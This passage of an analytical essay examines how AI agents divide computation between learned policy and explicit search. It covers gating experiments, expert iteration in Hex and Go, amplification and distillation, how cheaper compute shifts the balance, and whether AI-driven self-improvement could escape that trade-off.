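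With no penalty on computation, the model answered directly only 11.8% of the time. At the highest penalty tested, it did so 39.8% of the time and used 35.5% less computation for updates. Moderate penalties reduced this computation by about 30% and gave slightly better answers on average than no penalty, which suggests that the controller updated too often without one. The controller made worse mistakes with some other models. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics by about 10 percentage points, so it had not reliably learned to let a model answer directly when that gave better answers.

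### When one method takes everything

The value of computation implies that an agent should never search if, in every case it meets, the expected gain from even the most useful search is no greater than the penalty for running it. In the two-move example, the program should never start if the penalty for a simulation is 0.083 or more. Training can also make search pointless, however small the penalty. If training had already established that B wins between 60% and 80% of the time, no simulation could make A the better move. Training only has to narrow down the actions' values enough that further search wouldn't change the choice.

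Labiosa and Hanna's agent reached this point. When the policy's training covered all the tasks, the gate stopped triggering planning. In another experiment, they kept training the policy on the plans that search produced, and the agent learned enough from them to shift to fully reactive control in all three environments tested. But the agent met the same limited set of tasks throughout, so these results don't show what would happen if new tasks kept arriving.

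An agent can also rely on search for every decision. If search takes no time or compute and its model of the world is accurate, the agent loses nothing by always planning. The INTACT result suggests that an accurate model matters as much as low time and compute use. In practice, even a fast search takes some time, so constant planning is best for an agent with a good policy only if it gains something from search in nearly every case.

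At either extreme the designer could remove the gate, since its output would never change. An agent between the extremes needs a way to choose between planning and reacting, and the most successful methods in these experiments were learned. The balance may also shift back towards search after a period of reactive control, for example if a policy with limited capacity forgets old skills as it learns new ones. Labiosa and Hanna have not yet tested whether their gate would switch back to planning in that case.

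## Whether self-improvement would shift the balance or escape it

Labiosa and Hanna's agent learned from its own plans until it no longer needed to plan. A self-improving system could repeat that process on harder and harder problems, searching for good answers, learning them, then searching again from a better starting point. Game programs already run this loop, so they give some idea of how it affects the division between learned policy and explicit search.

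### Expert iteration

Anthony and colleagues call the loop expert iteration. Their apprentice is a network that picks Hex moves in a single pass, and their expert is a tree search guided by that network. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches each position for a good move, and a new apprentice trains on the results. The new apprentice guides the expert in the next round.

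Each round can improve both the search and the network. The search examines the consequences of moves in one position, so it finds good moves that the network missed. The network learns from those moves and applies what it learned to positions that the search never examined. Its better guesses then guide the next search, which finds better moves with the same number of simulations.

The pace depends on how much the search adds and how much the copying loses. Let $u$ be the strength that search adds to the network guiding it, and $d$ the amount by which the new network falls short of the search it copies. One round then changes the network's strength by

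$$u - d.$$

Suppose a network rated 1,000 guides a search rated 1,600, and the next network reaches 1,500 by copying that search. Then $u$ is 600, $d$ is 100 and the network has gained 500 points. In the first Hex experiment, $d$ was close to zero, since the network played about evenly against the search it had copied.

The network's training target affects $d$. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the single move the search chose and another on the share of simulations the search gave to each move. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Its training put more weight on accuracy where the choice of move mattered and less on near ties.

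Later apprentices playing without search became stronger than earlier experts playing with it. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many. The loop also learned faster than a standard reinforcement-learning method that started from the same network and used no search.

Most of the running time went into searching for moves to copy. An agent trained this way might later answer every question in one pass, but much of its training compute would have gone to search. So if self-improvement reduces search when the agent acts, it may do so partly by moving that search into training.

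### Amplification and distillation

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes the same loop in terms that also apply outside games. Amplification means calling a fast model many times to get a better answer than one call would give. Distillation then trains the model to give that better answer directly. In Go, the amplification is a tree search. A question-answering model could instead break a question into pieces and answer each one, or think for longer. As the model improves, so does the amplified system, so the model is always trained toward a "moving target". Christiano was interested in the loop for safety reasons. If thinking longer preserved a system's good aims, the loop might produce a very capable system that still had them.

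Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) calls this arguably a form of recursive self-improvement. In the version it sketches for language models, a developer would let a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, then train a successor to give the same final answers without the hidden reasoning. The developer would then repeat the process with the successor. The method has worked in Go, where AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. But Ord thinks it is unclear whether it would work for language models. It might plateau early, need a much larger network at every round, or take years of engineering.

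*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term "self-improvement" broadly, including cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In that sense self-improvement has already begun, and the open question is how far it will go.

### What stops the loop

The network stops improving when $u = d$. This can happen because the search returns only the move the network would have made anyway, as in noughts and crosses, so $u$ falls to zero. Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero's training as converging towards such a fixed point.

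AlphaGo Zero's training made both the policy and the search much stronger, but it levelled off after 40 days, well before the search became redundant. Ord explains that the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. Search still added 2,130 Elo points, so $d$ had grown until it cancelled a large $u$. This figure overstates $u$ somewhat, because the rated program searched for five seconds a move and the program in training for only 0.4 seconds. A larger network might have copied more of the search, but it would also have guided a stronger one.

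Bad answers can also stop the loop. In Go, the rules determine who won, and one reader of Christiano's post pointed out that even a simulated game between two poor players ends with a real winner, which keeps the network's estimates tied to actual results. In mathematics and programming, proof checkers and tests can check the answers. In most other fields, a person or another model has to judge them, and the network then learns any mistakes the judge misses.

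A checker's mistakes matter most on hard problems, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 30% of a model's attempts are right, 89% of the accepted answers will be right, which is good training data. If only 1% of attempts are right, as might happen on harder problems, just 16% of the accepted answers will be. The checker is therefore nearly useless for the problems that most need search, though it is adequate for moderately hard ones. With a proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof, every accepted proof is right, however hard the problem.

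A poor checker doesn't clearly favour search over learned intuition, though, because an agent that can't recognise a right answer also gains less from generating many answers when it faces a problem.

### What cheaper computation changes

Many improvements an AI system might make to its successors would reduce the cost of computation. Ord's list of possible feedback loops includes faster chips, better chip designs and more efficient training. The storage model and the exchange-rate model from earlier sections give definite predictions about the effects of such improvements.

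In the storage model, a problem type is worth learning if its share of cases exceeds $t/(n(C-c))$, where $t$ is the cost of learning it, $n$ the number of cases, and $C$ and $c$ the costs of a search and of a stored answer. If every kind of computation becomes ten times cheaper, $t$, $C$ and $c$ all fall tenfold and the threshold stays where it was. Changes to only one of these quantities do move it. The table starts from the earlier example of a million cases and a million problem types:

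| Change | Share of cases answered from storage |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| All computation 10 times cheaper | 49% |
| Learning alone 10 times cheaper | 65% |
| Search alone about 10 times cheaper | 33% |
| 10 times as many cases | 65% |

A general fall in the cost of computation would probably increase storage in the end, but only because people usually use a system more when computation is cheaper.

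The exchange-rate model concerns money or compute rather than cases. There the best test-time share of the budget is $1/(1+g)$, where $g$ measures how readily training replaces search. No price appears in that formula, so even making training alone cheaper has no effect on it. If training becomes $m$ times cheaper, the designer minimises

$$\frac{T}{m} + NK\,T^{-g},$$

and at the minimum the training bill $T/m$ is still $g$ times the test-time bill. The designer trains the system more and lets it search less on each decision, but divides the budget as before.

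The split between training and test-time work changes only if $g$ changes. At $g = 3$, a tenfold increase in training would replace a thousandfold increase in search, and test-time work would take 25% of the budget. At $g = 0.5$, it would replace only about a threefold increase, and test-time work would take 67%. Jones measured a rate of 1.18 in Hex, which gives a test-time share of 46%.

We can think of $g$ as the gain from ten times more training divided by the gain from ten times more thinking. A discovery that doubled both gains would make the system far better but leave $g$ unchanged. Networks that generalised better would raise $g$, while models that made better use of long reasoning would lower it. Self-improvement could plausibly produce either kind of improvement, or both at once.

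Some new training methods do change $g$, because their benefit depends on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the benefit grew steadily between those sizes, it would multiply $g$ by about 1.11. Starting from the Hex rate, the test-time share would fall from 46% to 43%. Shifting the budget much would take several such methods, with no matching progress in search.

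### Share of cases and share of spending

The fraction of cases that need search can be very different from the fraction of compute that search uses, because each searched case takes so much more work. In the storage model, a search costs 101 units and a stored answer costs 1. With training included, the best mixture looks like this:

| Number of cases | Cases that need search | Total compute spent on search |
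|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 51% | 87% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% |
| 1 billion | 3% | 24% |

In the last row, search accounts for almost three-quarters of the compute used for answering, excluding training, even though the agent answers 97 questions in 100 immediately. Someone watching the agent might therefore wrongly conclude that it had almost stopped searching.

As use keeps growing, the agent in the storage model eventually learns every type of problem and stops searching. In the exchange-rate model, quality can always be improved further, so the split stays constant until each decision takes only a single pass. Which model fits a self-improving system better depends largely on whether the system runs out of new problems.

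### Algorithms as stored search

A system can also store the result of a search as a procedure. Claude's long search for a 3-SAT algorithm needed to succeed only once, and anyone who runs the algorithm now benefits from that search without repeating it.

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simpler example. For 1,071 and 462, trying every candidate could take 462 tests, but Euclid's method takes three divisions. Dividing 1,071 by 462 leaves 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and dividing 147 by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. The method has been proved to work for every pair of whole numbers, and a procedure proved correct has no amortization gap. It also takes only a few lines to write down, whereas a network trained on worked examples would need far more memory and might still fail on unusual numbers.

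Algorithms found by AI could push the balance in either direction. Euclid's method removes a search altogether. A better tree search or SAT solver reduces the compute that search needs, so fewer answers are worth storing. Some algorithms help both sides. Ord mentions a more efficient way to multiply matrices that AI found in 2022. Since neural networks mostly multiply matrices, a general improvement in matrix multiplication would speed up both training and use and leave the balance roughly unchanged.

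Copying makes even small improvements worth searching for. Suppose an algorithm takes a billion units of compute to find and saves one unit each time it runs. An agent with a million cases should never look for it, but ten thousand such agents that shared it would save ten times the compute used to find it. A trained network's weights can be shared in the same way. A self-improving system with many copies would therefore store results that no single agent could justify searching for, and it could do this while using more compute for search than ever.

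### The case for escape

All these predictions assume that future systems will still store some answers, work out others, and use more compute for the ones they work out. The argument that self-improvement could escape the balance is that it might produce a system different enough to make this assumption false.

A self-improving agent might run on hardware that makes the distinction between policy and search meaningless. Such a device could take in a problem and physically settle into an answer, like the networks in Forst and Glöckner's model of decisions but vastly larger. Its memories and its deliberation would be the same physical process. Settling would still take time and energy, and if waiting longer sometimes improved the answer, the user would still have to decide how long to wait. That decision would disappear only if every answer arrived at full quality in the same short time.

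Speed alone would not produce such a device. In a game with 30 legal moves per turn, examining a million times as many sequences extends an exhaustive search by only about four moves.

A system could also escape the balance by meeting only problems it has already learned. This happens in the storage model after enough use, and Labiosa and Hanna's agent did it on a small scale. A system that ran the same factory for decades might do it too. But even a slow supply of new problems prevents it. If one case in 100 is new, and search uses 101 times as much compute as recall, search takes about half of the compute spent on answering.

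This route is also hard to reconcile with self-improvement, because designing a better successor is a new problem each time. A system is therefore more likely to run out of new problems after it stops improving than while it is improving. This argument assumes that no fixed procedure for designing successors keeps working, which nobody has shown.

Self-improvement might become so fast that limits on computation stop mattering. In many models, a system's capability $A$ grows at a rate of $kA^r$, and if $r$ is greater than 1, $A$ becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord objects that real improvement comes in rounds, each of which takes time. Since each round adds only a finite gain, capability could become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shortened quickly enough for infinitely many to fit.

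Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of speeding up computers. If the first doubling in speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, computers are only 64 times faster after four years. From then on they become about 4,000 times faster every year, but at every moment the system still has a finite amount of computation to divide between intuition and search. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time per doubling can shrink all the way to zero. That is a physical assumption, though a much safer one than most forecasts about AI.

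The argument that successor designs may be unrecognisable is the hardest to answer. People have only seen agents that evolved, that people designed, or that learned largely from people's work, and the best program for a given machine may resemble none of them. Even an unrecognisable successor could not exceed Shannon's limit on what a fixed memory can store, or Hartmanis and Stearns's limit on what can be computed in a fixed amount of time. But neither result proves that it would use its extra time to compare alternatives. A successor could therefore abandon search as people now understand it and still have to decide how much computation to use on each case.

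### What AI-assisted research shows so far

AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. The independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

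If the estimate is right, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments as well as researchers' work, and that better models depend on more than better algorithms. Under rough assumptions about each of these inputs, doubling the overall pace takes something like ten times as much research labour.

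Others dispute how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below half. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, possibly because of the same kind of training.

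That last explanation matters here because this training teaches models to think for longer. If nostalgebraist is right, part of what looks like self-improvement is a shift towards search that people had already discovered.

Better algorithms seem to matter more than larger training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, and reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. But "algorithmic progress" covers better ways to store knowledge as well as better ways to reason, and the published figures don't separate them. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, lists several models by their pretraining loss and their score on a capability index. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model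 predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 predicted text about as well as GPT-4o before reinforcement learning, but scored 22 points higher on the index after it. Reinforcement learning improved o3's policy and taught it to search by writing out long reasoning, so the 22-point gap reflects both the better policy and the added search. GPT-4.5, which answers without long reasoning, predicted text better than any of the others but scored below both reasoning models.

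Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, when search seemed to be gaining on storage. More recent figures show learned prediction improving faster too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so progress on other subjects may differ. But the loss measures how well a model predicts text without written reasoning, so it is a fairly direct measure of what training has stored.

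Learned intuition and explicit search have both improved quickly, and nobody outside the companies knows which has improved more for the same amount of compute. A doubling in the pace of progress is compatible with a rising $g$, a falling $g$ or no change.

### How to tell which way the balance moves

The most direct evidence would come from measuring $g$ again for each generation of models that AI helped to design, using problems that people posed after training ended. If a tenfold increase in training replaced 15 times as much thinking in one generation and 100 times as much in the next, self-improvement would be shifting the balance towards learned policies. If the number fell, the balance would be shifting towards explicit search. If it stayed the same while the models became much stronger, they would be improving without shifting the balance.

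Data on how companies allocate their compute would help confirm the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this allocation, along with how much of developers' research AI performs. To help here, the figures would have to separate the compute used to fit a network from the compute used to search for its training examples. They would also have to include how much customers use the models, because a company with twice as many customers uses more compute to answer them even if its models haven't changed.

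AI research offers another test. Tadepalli describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which ones work, which is a search where testing each idea takes substantial resources. An AI researcher with better judgement would need fewer experiments to find each improvement. If the number of experiments per improvement fell steadily, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, that would show learned intuition replacing search in the work that produces the next system.

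A system that had escaped the balance would solve new and difficult problems as often in one brief attempt as with a thousand times more computation, and its successors would do the same on even harder problems. This would be evidence of escape only if the success rate were high, because a system that failed equally often with and without the extra computation might simply be bad at search.
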